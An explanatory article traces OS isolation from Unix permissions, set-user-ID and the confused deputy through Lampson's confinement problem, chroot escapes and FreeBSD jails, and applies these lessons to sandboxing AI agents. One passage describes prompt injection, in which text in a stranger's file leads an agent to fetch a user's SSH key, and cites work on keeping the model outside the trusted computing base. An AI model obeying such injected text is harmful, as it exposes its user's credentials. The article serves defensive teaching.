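# From Unix user accounts to browser sandboxes and containers: how operating systems isolate programs, and what this teaches about confining AI agents

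## What does it mean for a computer to isolate one program from another?

An operating system isolates programs by running them on the same machine so that none can read, alter or disrupt another's data without permission. This protects people who share a computer from one another. A computer's only user needs isolation too, because programs have bugs, and an attacker who takes over one program would want to reach everything else on the machine.

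Isolating programs became a problem in the late 1950s, when computers first held several running programs at once. Edgar Codd, who worked on IBM's STRETCH computer, wanted to stop one program from making "accidental or fraudulent" changes to another, according to *The Ideal Versus the Real* (Randal, 2019), a history of virtual machines and containers. Designers of the time responded by giving a small piece of system software unrestricted access to the hardware and denying that access to all other software. Mainstream operating systems still work this way.

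Suppose Alice opens a file from a stranger with a program on her own computer. Her home directory, the folder for her personal files, also holds a private key for SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote machine. She never set a passphrase on the key, so anyone with a copy can log in to her employer's servers as her. An honest developer wrote the program, but it has a bug, and the stranger built the file to exploit that bug. Once the program loads the file, it carries out the stranger's instructions. Isolation designs differ in whether they let the program read the key and whether they let it send the key out. A design may prevent the sending without preventing the reading.

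### Processes, the kernel and system calls

When someone starts a program, the operating system loads its instructions from disk into memory and begins to execute them. This creates a process, which *The Abstraction* (Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) defines as a running program. Each process has its own memory and set of open files. If Alice starts the same program twice, she has two processes, and a change in one's memory does not affect the other's memory.

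The kernel is the privileged core of the operating system that controls memory, devices and processes. (Papers from the early 1970s usually call it the supervisor.) It relies on hardware to keep processes apart. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the simplest version, in which a processor register holds two numbers, a base and a bound. If the base is 40,000 and the bound is 10,000, the running program can access memory locations 40,000 to 49,999, and the hardware rejects any reference outside that range.

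A hostile program would try to load different numbers into the register, so the processor keeps a single privileged bit and allows code to change the register only while that bit is on. The kernel runs with the bit on, and ordinary programs run with it off. A program can't turn the bit on and continue running its own code, because the only instruction it can use to turn the bit on also jumps to a fixed entry point inside the kernel. Modern processors use tables of memory pages instead of the two numbers, but the logic is the same.

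A process uses that jump into the kernel to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. To read the stranger's file, Alice's program makes an `open` call with the file's name. The kernel checks whether to allow the call. If it does, it returns a small number that stands for the open file, and the program passes that number to `read` to get the contents. Contacting another computer takes other calls, such as `connect` and `send`. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* lists several hundred system calls and describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel.

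Both questions about Alice's key are therefore largely questions about system calls. A program reads the key with `open` and `read`, and normally sends it to the stranger with `connect` and `send`. System calls also make up much of the kernel's attack surface, the set of interfaces through which an attacker can reach the code that enforces a boundary. A hostile process can pass strange arguments to the kernel code behind any call.

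### Whose rights count

When a process makes an `open` call, the kernel has to identify on whose behalf it is acting. The system grants permissions to an entity called the principal, which Saltzer and Schroeder also describe as the unit of accountability. On a traditional Unix machine the principal is a user account, so Alice's mail program and her games all run with Alice's permissions. Miller, Yee and Shapiro explain in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) why designers chose such a coarse principal. If each file carries a list of who may use it, somebody has to keep that list up to date, which is hard when its entries change as quickly as processes start and stop. Accounts change rarely, and an administrator can know the people behind them.

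A trust boundary separates two parts of a system when one does not rely on the other to behave well. If Alice and Bob share a machine, there is a trust boundary between their accounts, and Alice's private files should be safe whatever Bob runs. Tufts University's guide to threat modeling also includes the boundaries between separate processes and between user memory and kernel memory. Drawing a boundary on a diagram does not commit anyone to defending it. *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, gives the example of User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks before a program gets administrator rights. Microsoft gave up on treating it as a boundary before it shipped, because the company's own security staff had shown that they could not defend it.

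The trusted computing base is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for a boundary to hold. The US standards agency NIST includes hardware, firmware and software in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*. For the boundary between Alice and Bob, the base includes the processor's memory checks, the kernel and the program that verifies passwords at login. Alice's file viewer is not part of it, because Bob's files stay safe even if the viewer malfunctions badly. "Trusted" means that the boundary depends on these components, not that they are trustworthy. A bug in any of them can break the boundary, so designers try to keep the base small.

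Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for rights that a program exercises without selecting them. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself if it recognises a worthy visitor. Unix files work like this. A program that calls `open` supplies a file name but no credential, and whether the request succeeds depends on which user the program runs as. A calculator program that Alice starts can open her letters as her word processor can, although no calculator needs to. Ambient authority also makes it easier to create a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own rights for someone who lacks them. Miller and colleagues prefer object capabilities, which are unforgeable handles that both name a resource and grant the right to use it.

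### Design principles from 1975

When Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, penetration exercises against many different general-purpose machines had all given users access to information they had no right to see. They argued that security is difficult partly because it is a negative requirement. The designer has to show that no forbidden path exists, and everyday use never tries the forbidden paths. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Two of these, open design and separation of privilege, matter less for the history of isolation than the other six.

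Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. Alice's viewer needs the file she opened but not her SSH key. The principle limits the damage from an error and makes investigation easier, because fewer programs could have misused any given right.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and it must be careful about reusing the results of earlier checks, which may be out of date if a permission has been withdrawn. As a shortcut, Unix checks a file's permissions at `open` and does not repeat the check at each later `read`.

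A system with fail-safe defaults refuses access unless a rule grants it. The argument for this design is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If the designer leaves something off the list of permitted things, someone who is blocked from legitimate work will complain. In a system that lists what is forbidden instead, an omission lets an intruder through, and there may be no sign of it for years.

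Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Ordinary use does not reveal unwanted access paths, so reviewers have to look for them line by line, which is practical only if the code is short. Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that all users share and depend on, since each shared part may carry information between users and a mistake in it harms everyone. The two principles can conflict, because one shared component often takes less code than several private ones.

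Psychological acceptability means that protection should be easy enough for people to apply correctly out of habit, and that it should match their own idea of what they want to protect. If Alice has to translate "this program may see my holiday photos" into settings that use very different terms, she will make errors.

Saltzer and Schroeder treated these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A violation is a sign of possible trouble and a reason to check whether that part of the design has a real problem.

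### The confinement problem

Most of those principles concern who can get at data. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, had asked what a program might do with data it was legitimately given. A customer runs a service, which is a program that someone else owns and the customer does not trust. Suppose Alice gives her income figures to a tax calculator. Even if the calculator can reach nothing else of hers, it can still hurt her in two ways. It may compute the wrong tax, which leaves her with the wrong answer as evidence, or it may pass her figures to its owner, generally without leaving her any sign. The confinement problem is how to prevent such a leak.

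Lampson sorts the escape routes into three kinds of channel. One kind, the storage channel, uses anything the kernel maintains that the service can write and an outside program can read. The simplest example is a file in the owner's directory. File locks can also carry data. On systems that refuse to open a file that another program already has open, the service can open a file to signal a one and close it to signal a zero, while a cooperating program tries to open the same file and notes whether the attempt fails. With three files, one for the data and two to keep the programs in step, the service can transmit bits without writing to any of them.

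Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill in Lampson's example. The owner has to receive the bill, and the service can encode data in the amount. Restricting the bill's format reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero.

A covert channel carries information through something that was never meant to carry it. The service might compute heavily for a moment and then pause, while an accomplice program on the same machine measures how fast its own work runs. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the service has any effect on the machine. Even at one bit per second, the 256-bit secret in one common type of SSH key would escape in a little over four minutes. But the stranger would need their own program running on Alice's machine to pick it up, so this is a much more serious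 worry on shared servers than on her laptop.

Total isolation, a rule that forbids a confined program to call any other program, would prevent leaks if the program also kept no memory from one run to the next. Lampson considers this rule "quite impractical" because the other programs include the kernel. A program could hardly run without the kernel's services, but it can leak information through them. The file-lock trick does this with system calls that look harmless, and the trick with the machine's load uses work the kernel does without an explicit request, such as dividing up processor time.

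The transitivity rule is the workable replacement. If a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that second program must be confined too. The kernel cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it as part of the trusted computing base. The kernel must then block every channel. Lampson thought this was possible in principle, but said there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. For covert channels, the kernel could slow the service down or add pointless disk activity until its visible behaviour matched what the customer had specified. This takes a lot of computing resources, so a customer who can accept some leakage may settle for a limit on the rate at which data leaks.

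Whether Alice's program can read the key is a matter of access, and whether it can send the key out is a matter of confinement. Lampson's program works for an enemy from the start, while Alice's begins to do so only when it reads the file.

An attacker can turn an AI agent against its user more easily. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model requests an action, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction. A persuasive sentence in the stranger's file could therefore get the agent to fetch the key, even if the software has no bug.

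*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that many agent systems include the model in the trusted computing base, where a guard that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets an attacker exploit the other 1%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for keeping the model outside the trusted computing base, so that the surrounding system handles its requests as a kernel handles those of a hostile process. On that view, an agent is another untrusted program, and the older designs below are relevant to it. They differ most in whom or what they treat as a separate party.

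| Date | Design | Principal it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Unix user accounts | Each person with an account |
| 1979 | chroot | No new principal; a process keeps its account but sees only part of the file system |
| 2000 | FreeBSD jails | A group of processes with its own, weakened administrator |
| 2002 | Privilege separation in OpenSSH | One part of a program, apart from the rest |
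| 2008 | Chrome's multi-process sandbox | The web as a whole, apart from the user |
| 2013 | Docker containers | Each packaged application, with all its processes |
| 2018 | Chrome's Site Isolation | Each website |
| 2025 onward | Sandboxes for AI agents | The agent, apart from the user it works for |

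## What did Unix user accounts protect, and what did they leave exposed?

Unix user accounts protect each person's files from other people who use the same computer, but they do very little to protect a person from the programs they run. The design dates from when computers cost too much for a single user, so many people worked on one machine at once through terminals (time-sharing), and the main concern was an intruder who had another account on the machine.

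*The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System* (Ritchie, 1980) traces Unix to 1969, when Bell Labs was pulling out of Multics, an earlier time-sharing system. A few programmers who had worked on Multics, including Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, wanted to keep the kind of computing it had given them, and Thompson began a small replacement on a little-used machine. In 1971 the group shared its next computer with three typists from the patent department. That computer had no memory protection, so any test of a new program could crash the system while the typists were working. User accounts could not prevent this, because they depend on hardware that keeps processes apart. Later models had such hardware, and by 1978 the group's machine served 125 users, up to 33 at a time (Ritchie and Thompson, *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*).

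Ritchie and Thompson credit Multics with the form of Unix's calls for reading and writing files, and with the name and general functions of the shell, the program that reads a user's typed commands and starts other programs. To protect files, both systems give every process the identity of a responsible user and compare that identity with a record attached to the file. On Multics the record was a list of any length. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) describes lists that could let a whole project read and write a file while shutting out one named member.

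Unix gives each file a few permission bits instead of an access control list. If Alice wants Bob to read her file, Carol to change it and everyone else to stay out, the bits can't express that. But long lists could confuse users. Saltzer named the complexity of the user interface as one of the two major weaknesses of Multics protection, because a confused user may grant too much access and find out too late. Ritchie (1977), in *The UNIX Time-sharing System*, a retrospective, judged the Unix scheme too coarse for some sites but usually adequate. Most sites put all their users in the same group.

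### How the kernel checks a request for a file

Each user has a numeric user ID (UID). When Alice logs in, a system process checks her name and password against the password file, sets its own UID to hers, then replaces its own program with the shell. Every process the shell starts inherits her UID, and so do the processes those start. When one of them creates a file, the kernel records Alice's UID as the file's owner. It also records a group, a set of users that an administrator has defined.

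A Unix file has nine permission bits, three each for its owner, other members of its group and all remaining users. Each set of three bits controls reading the file, writing to it and executing it as a program. The original version of Ritchie and Thompson's paper (1974) described only two sets, one for the owner and one for everyone else.

*On the Security of UNIX* (Ritchie, 1977) describes how the kernel checks file permissions. The kernel first compares the process's UID with the file's owner, and if they match, it uses only the owner's bits. Otherwise it compares the groups, and if those match, it uses the group's bits. If neither matches, it uses the bits for others. Linux still works this way (Linux manual, *path_resolution(7)*).

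The kernel never combines the permissions for owner, group and others, which can produce odd results. Suppose Alice writes some notes about her colleagues, assigns the file to the group `staff`, and sets the bits to 110 000 100. Other members of `staff` can't read the file, but users outside the group can.

| Process runs for | Match | Bits used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, UID 1001 | Owner | 110 | May read and write |
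| Bob, UID 1002, in `staff` | Group | 000 | No access |
| Carol, UID 1003, not in `staff` | Neither | 100 | May read |

Bob can't read the file, although Carol can, because he belongs to `staff`, so the kernel applies the group bits to him and never checks the last three. If Alice changed the bits to 000 100 100, Bob and Carol could both read the file, but her own programs couldn't. As the owner, she could change the bits back.

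Directories have the same nine permission bits as files, but the bits have different meanings. Write permission on a directory lets a user create and delete files in it, so if Alice leaves a directory writable, Bob can delete a file there, even one he isn't allowed to read. Unix also represents devices such as disks and terminals as files, so the same permission check applies to them. Ritchie warns that this creates a trap for administrators, because anyone who can read the file that represents a disk can read everything stored on it, whatever the permissions on the individual files.

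Alice's SSH key would normally have the bits 110 000 000. Bob's programs don't run as the owner, so they get no access. The buggy file viewer runs with Alice's UID, 1001, so the kernel applies the owner's bits and lets it read the key.

### Running a program as somebody else

Nine bits cannot express some reasonable permissions. An accounting file, for example, holds records of everyone's computer use, but each user should be able to read only their own. To handle such cases, Ritchie (1979) adds one more bit in *Protection of data file contents*, a patent Bell Labs applied for in 1973. If this set-user-ID bit is on for a program file, whoever runs the program temporarily acts with the UID of the file's owner. The system therefore keeps both a real UID, which records who started the process, and an effective UID, which it uses in permission checks.

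In the patent's example, a user named TED (UID 18) needs data from CFILE, a file that belongs to BOB (UID 33). Only the file's owner has permission to access it. BOB has written a program, PROLL, that everyone may execute, and has turned on its set-user-ID bit.

1. TED runs PROLL, and the system confirms that non-owners may execute it.
2. The system finds the set-user-ID bit on and changes the effective UID from 18 to 33.
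3. PROLL opens CFILE. The effective UID now matches the owner, so the owner's bits apply and the request succeeds.
4. PROLL does what BOB programmed it to do. If CFILE holds accounting records, PROLL can look up the real UID, which is still 18, and show TED only the record for that number.
5. PROLL ends, and the effective UID goes back to 18.

TED never gets general access to CFILE. He gets a service that BOB designed, and BOB needed no administrator to set it up.

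In practice, Unix systems used the set-user-ID bit mostly for their own privileged functions. Unix exempts one account, the super-user or root, from the usual permission checks, and some system calls work only for root, including, in the 1970s, the one that creates a directory. Each directory must contain two standard entries, `.` for itself and `..` for its parent, and the kernel kept ordinary programs from writing to directories so that nobody could damage this structure. Ordinary users still needed to create directories, so the command for this belonged to root and had its set-user-ID bit on. When Alice ran it, it checked whether she was allowed to create a directory in that place, created an empty one with root's rights, and added the two entries.

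### Why each of these programs has to be correct

In that sequence, the command checks Alice's entitlement outside the kernel. The kernel receives only a request from root, which it grants. If the programmer got the check wrong, any user could create directories anywhere. A worse bug, letting an attacker run their own code inside the command, would open every file on the machine. The trusted computing base for the boundary between Alice and Bob therefore includes every set-user-ID program that root owns. A flaw in BOB's PROLL is less serious, since it exposes only what BOB can reach.

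This makes the Unix design less compact than it looks. Ritchie put the operating system at about 12,500 lines of C. Saltzer estimated that the most protected part of Multics had some 300 modules averaging perhaps 200 lines each, or about 60,000 lines in total. The comparison is rough because the systems differed in language and scope, but Unix clearly had less code to review. However, the 12,500 lines don't include the privileged commands.

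An early `mail` command shows what could go wrong with set-user-ID programs. It belonged to root and had the set-user-ID bit on so that it could deliver messages into directories closed to everyone but their owners. Ritchie calls the program "rather dumb", because anyone could use it to mail themselves another person's private file. A user could also write a line in the format of the password file that described a root login, create a second name for the password file in a public directory, and mail the line to that name. The command would add the line to the password file, and the user could then log in as root and take complete control of the system.

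Even if a set-user-ID program has no bugs, other users with write permission on its file can copy their own program over it and run that with the owner's rights. Early Unix also let users attach their own disks without checking the contents, which could include a root-owned set-user-ID program that opened a shell without asking for a password.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* gave the failure in the mail command its usual name. In it, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's operating system protected files in much the same way as Unix.

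Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. The staff later changed the compiler to record which language features people used in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. Because ordinary users could not write to that directory, the staff gave the compiler a permission called the "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. SYSX also held the company's billing information, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because it had the license, and the billing information was lost.

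No single line of code was clearly wrong. The compiler couldn't reject every file outside the user's own directory, because sending output to another directory is useful. It couldn't reject everything in SYSX either, since some users might legitimately have access to files there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler. A special rule for BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to update it with every new file. Hardy says the code was correct until the staff granted the license. To foresee the danger, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

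Checking the user's identity as well as the compiler's does not solve the problem. The system needs to allow the write to STAT, although the user has no right to that file, and refuse the write to BILL, although the compiler does have the right. If the kernel checks only the compiler's rights, or accepts either party's, it allows both writes and the bills are lost. If it checks only the user's rights, or requires both parties to have the right, it refuses both writes and the statistics stop. No combination of the two identities works, because the kernel has no information about whose purpose each request serves. As Miller and colleagues put it, the compiler was entitled to its access and used it for the wrong purpose. *ACLs Don't* (2009) extends the argument to any exchange among more than two principals. It attributes cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page causes a visitor's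 browser to send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in, to the same error.

The compiler could instead check the user's rights itself, as the directory command does. It would have to do so everywhere it writes to a file the user named, and it would have to reproduce the system's own rules, which took fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down. A user might also change which file a name refers to after the check but before the compiler opens the file.

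Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing to act with the user's authority or its own. Later versions of Unix similarly let a set-user-ID program return to the real UID before it opens a file for the user. This works as long as the programmer remembers to do it every time. Hardy reports that some of Tymshare's programs soon needed more than two authorities, and that some of these authorities had nothing to do with files.

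His preferred solution was object capabilities. The compiler would hold one handle for STAT, and the user would pass it another for the debugging file. A user without access to BILL couldn't pass a handle for it. Unix already has something close to this in the file descriptor, the small number that `open` returns, which Miller and colleagues consider nearly equivalent to an object capability. In *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, a separate launcher with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. The Unix shell does much the same when a user redirects a program's output to a file. It opens the file before the program starts, and so before any set-user-ID bit takes effect, so a user who tried to redirect output to BILL would get an error.

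Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities prevent many confused deputy attacks but not all. An attacker who passes the deputy no handle may still influence which of the deputy's own files it writes to.

### What the designers conceded

Ritchie begins his security note by admitting that Unix "was not developed with security, in any realistic sense, in mind". He considered its protection of information almost adequate in theory and attributed most of the trouble to how people used it. Nearly all the standard commands created files that everyone could read and write, the opposite of a fail-safe default. By 1977 users could set a mask that withheld chosen permissions from every new file, but they had to know they needed it.

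Protection against disruption was much weaker. Any user could type a short loop that repeatedly created a directory and moved into it, which would fill the disk or use up the system's supply of file records. Ritchie calls Unix "essentially defenseless" against this kind of abuse and offers no easy fix. But staff could usually identify the person responsible, which is a reasonable defence among colleagues, and the group had not yet faced malicious users.

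Better settings and fewer bugs would have resolved many of these complaints, but ambient authority would still have given Alice's viewer all of her rights. Hardy points out that Trojan horses, programs with a hidden hostile purpose, depend on that authority. The nine bits also govern only files, so they can't stop the viewer from sending her key out.

The designers of Multics had planned a remedy for this problem. As Saltzer describes it, a user could make certain files accessible only from a compartment called "a", and then run a borrowed program in compartment "b". If Alice had kept her key in "a" and run the viewer in "b", she would have been safe from the stranger's file. But the Multics programmers had not finished compartments by 1973, and the Unix scheme has no equivalent.

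Root has the opposite problem of too much power in a single account. To make one privileged system call, the directory command had to run with the power to read and change every file on the machine. Ritchie calls the mere notion of a super-user a "blemish" on any protection scheme. Multics had a milder version of the same fault, since its accounting programs needed permission to read every directory to prepare bills for storage. Later systems restrict root in different ways. FreeBSD's jails confine it to part of the machine, while Linux divides its power into separate privileges and can limit them to one group of processes.

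### Giving accounts to programs

A Unix user ID (UID) is a number that need not belong to a person. Early Unix had accounts for chess and blackjack. Logging in to one started the game instead of the shell, and the player could do nothing else on the system. On Multics, the printer process had its own identity, so a user could prevent staff from accidentally printing a confidential file by leaving that identity off the file's access list.

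Administrators now routinely give web servers, databases and, more recently, AI agents their own service accounts, which no person logs in to. If an attacker takes over the web server by sending it a malformed request, the attacker's code runs with the server's UID. That code can't read Alice's key, for the same reason Bob can't. It can still read any file whose last three permission bits allow it, and it can make system calls, so it could exploit a kernel bug to bypass the permission checks altogether.

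Android, Google's operating system for phones, applies the idea to every app, giving each one its own UID at installation, normally from 10000 upwards, and a private directory that belongs to that UID. A phone usually has one human user, so UIDs are rarely needed to separate people. If Alice's photo editor has UID 10057 and her banking app has 10061, the kernel treats them like two people who share a computer. If a malicious photo exploits a bug in the editor, the editor still can't open the banking app's files. Early versions of Android also used a Unix group to control network access, and the kernel refused internet connections to any app outside it. A photo editor outside that group could not have sent anything out directly, even if an attacker controlled it.

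Apps do need some shared resources, such as the camera and the contact list. They request these from system services, which look up the caller's UID and check whether Alice has given that app permission. Each service holds rights that its callers lack, so Hardy's problem arises again, and developers have to keep the service's authority separate from each app's.

Miller and colleagues note that giving each program its own account also does not give separate rights to each running copy of that program. If Alice opens a bank statement and later opens the stranger's file in the same viewer, both copies of the viewer run with the same UID, so an exploit in the stranger's file can read whatever the viewer has saved from the statement.

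## Why was changing a program's root directory not enough?

Changing a program's root directory hides files from it, but the program still shares everything else with the rest of the machine, and a program running as root could regain access to the hidden files. The change affects only which files the program can name, not the program's user ID or any file's permission bits.

### How chroot works

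A Unix path that begins with a slash starts at the root directory, the top of the tree of files. Suppose Alice's SSH key is at `/home/alice/.ssh/key`. When her viewer tries to open it, the kernel starts at the root directory, finds the entry `home`, looks inside that for `alice`, and so on. The kernel records a root directory for each process, normally the same one for all of them. The `chroot` system call changes the record for one process, and any process it starts later inherits the change. If the viewer's root is now `/srv/viewer`, the kernel looks for the key at `/srv/viewer/home/alice/.ssh/key`. Nothing is there, so the call fails without the kernel checking the real key's permission bits.

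The chroot call first appeared in Seventh Edition Unix in 1979. Its code only checked that the caller was root and then changed the record of the caller's root directory. In *Whither chroot?* (2020), FreeBSD developer Warner Losh traced that code through later versions and showed that Bill Joy only moved existing code around in March 1982, when he is commonly said to have added the call to BSD, Berkeley's version of Unix. That story came from Joy's colleague Marshall Kirk McKusick. McKusick's recollection of the call's early use is still helpful. His best guess was that Joy wanted to build a new release of BSD using only the files in that release's own directory, so nothing from the installed system got mixed in.

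A build directory doesn't need strong isolation, and the first version had an obvious flaw. Harris (1983) explained in *Security*, a Usenet post, that a Seventh Edition process whose root was `/usr/guest` could use the path `/..` to reach `/usr`, the parent of its root. 4.1BSD and System III later fixed this by making `..` in a process's root directory lead back to that same directory.

People used the call for security anyway. Anonymous FTP servers, which let strangers download files without an account, relied on it to keep those strangers away from everything else. In 1991 Bill Cheswick of AT&T built what he called a "chroot Jail" to watch an intruder, according to Klara Systems, a FreeBSD consultancy. Poul-Henning Kamp, who later wrote FreeBSD's jails, told the same company that chroot was just a "name-space based hack". *Jails* (2000), Kamp and Watson's paper on that later work, also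 says that nobody had intended chroot as a security mechanism.

### What the program still shares

In *Security*, Watt (1983), a system administrator, considered using chroot to put guests somewhere they could harm only each other, and listed the obstacles. Guests would still share the processor with everyone else, so they could slow down the whole machine. Process numbers were also common to the whole machine, so a guest with root's powers could kill processes outside the environment. Even a guest without those powers could kill the processes of an outside user with the same UID, so Watt proposed adding a different multiple of 1,000 to the UIDs in each environment. Guests also needed terminals, through which they could disrupt other people's sessions.

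Watt thought the idea had merit because it put the main system's data out of reach. But he suggested that a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, would be simpler and would separate the two groups completely. His list left out the network. Cheswick included it in *Chroot*, a slide from a 2003 talk, along with attacks on the kernel through system calls.

### Why it did not hold root

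Root could use its other powers to defeat chroot. Inside the restricted directory, it could create a file representing the disk and read the whole disk through that file.

The restriction on names was weak too. The kernel blocks upward movement only when a lookup reaches the directory recorded as the process's root. Lookups can also start from other directories, such as the working directory, which the kernel uses for any path without a leading slash. LWN, a Linux news site, notes that chroot does not change the working directory and that a second call replaces the root set by the first. A process with root privileges could therefore set its root to a directory that did not contain its working directory, then climb the file tree from the working directory without passing through the new root.

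Kamp and Watson sort the known escapes into three classes: repeated calls to chroot, tricks with `..`, and use of directories the process already had open. FreeBSD's developers responded by recording the first root directory that chroot gave a process and never letting the process move above it. They also made chroot fail if the process had any directory open. These changes blocked the known escapes, but chroot still didn't isolate processes or the network, and it left most of root's powers intact.

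### FreeBSD jails

The demand for something stronger came from web hosting. Customers wanted to install and manage their own software, which on Unix usually requires root access, but a host could not safely give one customer root on a machine that held another's files. Customers also needed different versions of the same software. According to Klara Systems, Derrick Woolworth, who ran a hosting company, complained to Kamp that this forced the company to run many nearly idle machines. Woolworth paid Kamp to develop a solution and used it for a year before Kamp gave it to FreeBSD, which included it in version 4.0.

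A jail keeps a root account with its familiar powers but restricts what they apply to. Another solution would have been to divide root's powers and hand out only the harmless ones, but Kamp and Watson thought this was harder than it looks, because one privilege often leads to others. For example, a backup program that may read any file can read the secrets the system uses to verify logins, and so can become any user. Finer privileges also give administrators more to get wrong, and existing programs that check whether they are running as root would need changes.

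The root user creates a jail with a system call that specifies a directory, an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on a network) and a host name. The kernel stores these in a new record, attaches the record to the calling process, and runs the chroot code. Every process started inside the jail gets the same record. In the original design, a process could not leave its jail, and a process started outside could not join an existing one. No later system call could change the record, except that root inside the jail could change the host name unless the administrator had disabled this.

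The kernel checks the record in many places besides file lookups. If a jailed process tries to signal or debug another process, the kernel first checks that both are in the same jail. If a jailed process tries to accept connections on all of the machine's addresses, the kernel limits it to the jail's address. The kernel also replaces 127.0.0.1, which programs use to reach services on their own machine, with the jail's address.

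| Resource | After chroot alone | In a FreeBSD jail (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Only those under the new root, though root could escape | Only those under the new root, with the known escapes closed |
| Processes | All visible; the usual UID rules apply | Only those in the same jail |
| Network | Unchanged | One fixed address |
| Devices | Root can create new entries | Only those the host's administrator provides |
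| Root's powers | Unchanged | Mostly refused |
| Processor time | Shared | Shared |

Within a jail, root can still read, delete or change the owner of files that belong to any of the jail's users. It can stop any process there, switch between UIDs, and run services on the low-numbered network ports that Unix reserves for root. But it can't load code into the kernel, change the network configuration, mount file systems, create device entries or send network packets with a forged source address.

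To draw this line, Kamp and Watson reviewed every place where the kernel made an exception for root. Jailed root can use only about 35 of the roughly 260 exceptions they found. The rest are denied by default, so if a programmer who has never heard of jails adds a new privileged operation to the kernel, jailed root can't use it. This is an example of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. The jail facility took about 400 new lines of code, though the boundary also depends on the rest of the kernel.

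An administrator on the host can see and stop jailed processes, but those processes can't tell they are being watched. Kamp told Klara Systems about an early jail that held a badly written web application, which vandals kept defacing. A monitor outside the jail checked the site, and whenever it found damage, it stopped the jail and started a fresh one from a clean copy. The application was still as easy to break into, but each defacement lasted only seconds.

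### What jails left open

Kamp and Watson did not try to block covert channels, and two jailed processes can also communicate over the network. The first version did not stop one jail from taking most of the processor, which mattered to hosting companies with several paying customers on the same machine. Each jail had only one network address, and tools such as `ping` did not work inside because they needed a kind of network access that would have exposed everyone's traffic. Shutting down a jail was awkward because the host had no single command to kill every process in it.

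A jail also depends on the kernel to enforce its boundary correctly. In the December 2025 CCC talk *Escaping Containment*, researchers reported an audit of the kernel code that an attacker with root inside a jail can still reach. They found roughly 50 distinct issues. A flaw does not necessarily allow an escape, but this is a lot for a mechanism that had been in use for 25 years.

Some recent flaws resemble the old chroot escapes. In January 2026, FreeBSD (2026) announced a fix for one that affected jails whose administrator had let the jail's root user mount directories in new places, an option that is off by default. Such a mount could make the kernel resolve paths incorrectly and expose the host's whole file system. A second advisory, in February, described a flaw in jails that shared a channel for passing open files. One jail could pass another a directory from outside the receiving jail's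 root. FreeBSD explains that a lookup continues if it never encounters the jail's root directory. The kernel still enforced the boundary only at that directory, so a process that started from somewhere else could bypass it.

### What Virtuozzo, Linux-VServer and Solaris Zones added

Other developers were working on the same problem at about the same time. Virtuozzo, a commercial system for Linux, began with a proposal in November 1999 that already combined resource limits with separate views of the system. The OpenVZ project later published Virtuozzo's core as open source. Its *History* says that a public test in the summer of 2000 ran 5,000 environments, and that work on resource accounting for groups of processes started that September. Virtuozzo was released in January 2002.

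Linux-VServer was free from the start. Gelinas (2001), in *Announce*, told Linux developers that a host could now give customers the root password to their own virtual servers. Linux had already divided root's powers into separate Linux capabilities, and Gelinas added a limit on which of these a process could ever hold. Even a set-user-ID program owned by root could not exceed that limit.

Later versions also dealt with Watt's first complaint, the shared processor. *Linux-VServer* (Pötzl and Fiuczynski, 2007) describes a scheme in which each virtual server receives tokens at a fixed rate and uses one for every millisecond it runs. When it has none left, its processes wait. A server entitled to 10% of the processor receives 100 tokens a second. Servers also shared identical system files, and the kernel made a private copy for any server that changed one, so a new server needed a few megabytes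 of disk instead of about 500. A typical machine on PlanetLab, a research network, had one gigabyte of memory and hosted 40 to 100 virtual servers.

Sun's Solaris Zones (2004) put these parts into a commercial operating system, with tools to install and manage each zone. *Solaris Zones* (Price and Tucker, 2004) mentions a customer who had bought two servers because two small programs both needed the same network port. In addition to restricting what a process can see, the design permanently denies every process in a zone some of the system's privileges, so a process that found a way to see outside its zone would still be unable to write to the kernel's memory. The design also prevents an attack in which a zone's root user marks a program as set-user-ID root, and an accomplice with an ordinary account on the host runs it to take over the machine. Solaris blocks this by allowing only the host's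 root user into the directory that holds the zone.

Hosting companies liked these systems because they were cheap. Bottomley and Emelyanov (2014), in *Containers*, say that a machine could hold about three times as many of these environments as virtual machines, and that this difference often decided whether a hosting company made a profit. Both worked for Parallels, the company then behind Virtuozzo, so they had an interest in the comparison. They also note that hosting companies had been dealing with hostile root users since 2001, because anyone could rent an environment and get root inside it.

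### Hiding the name instead of refusing the request

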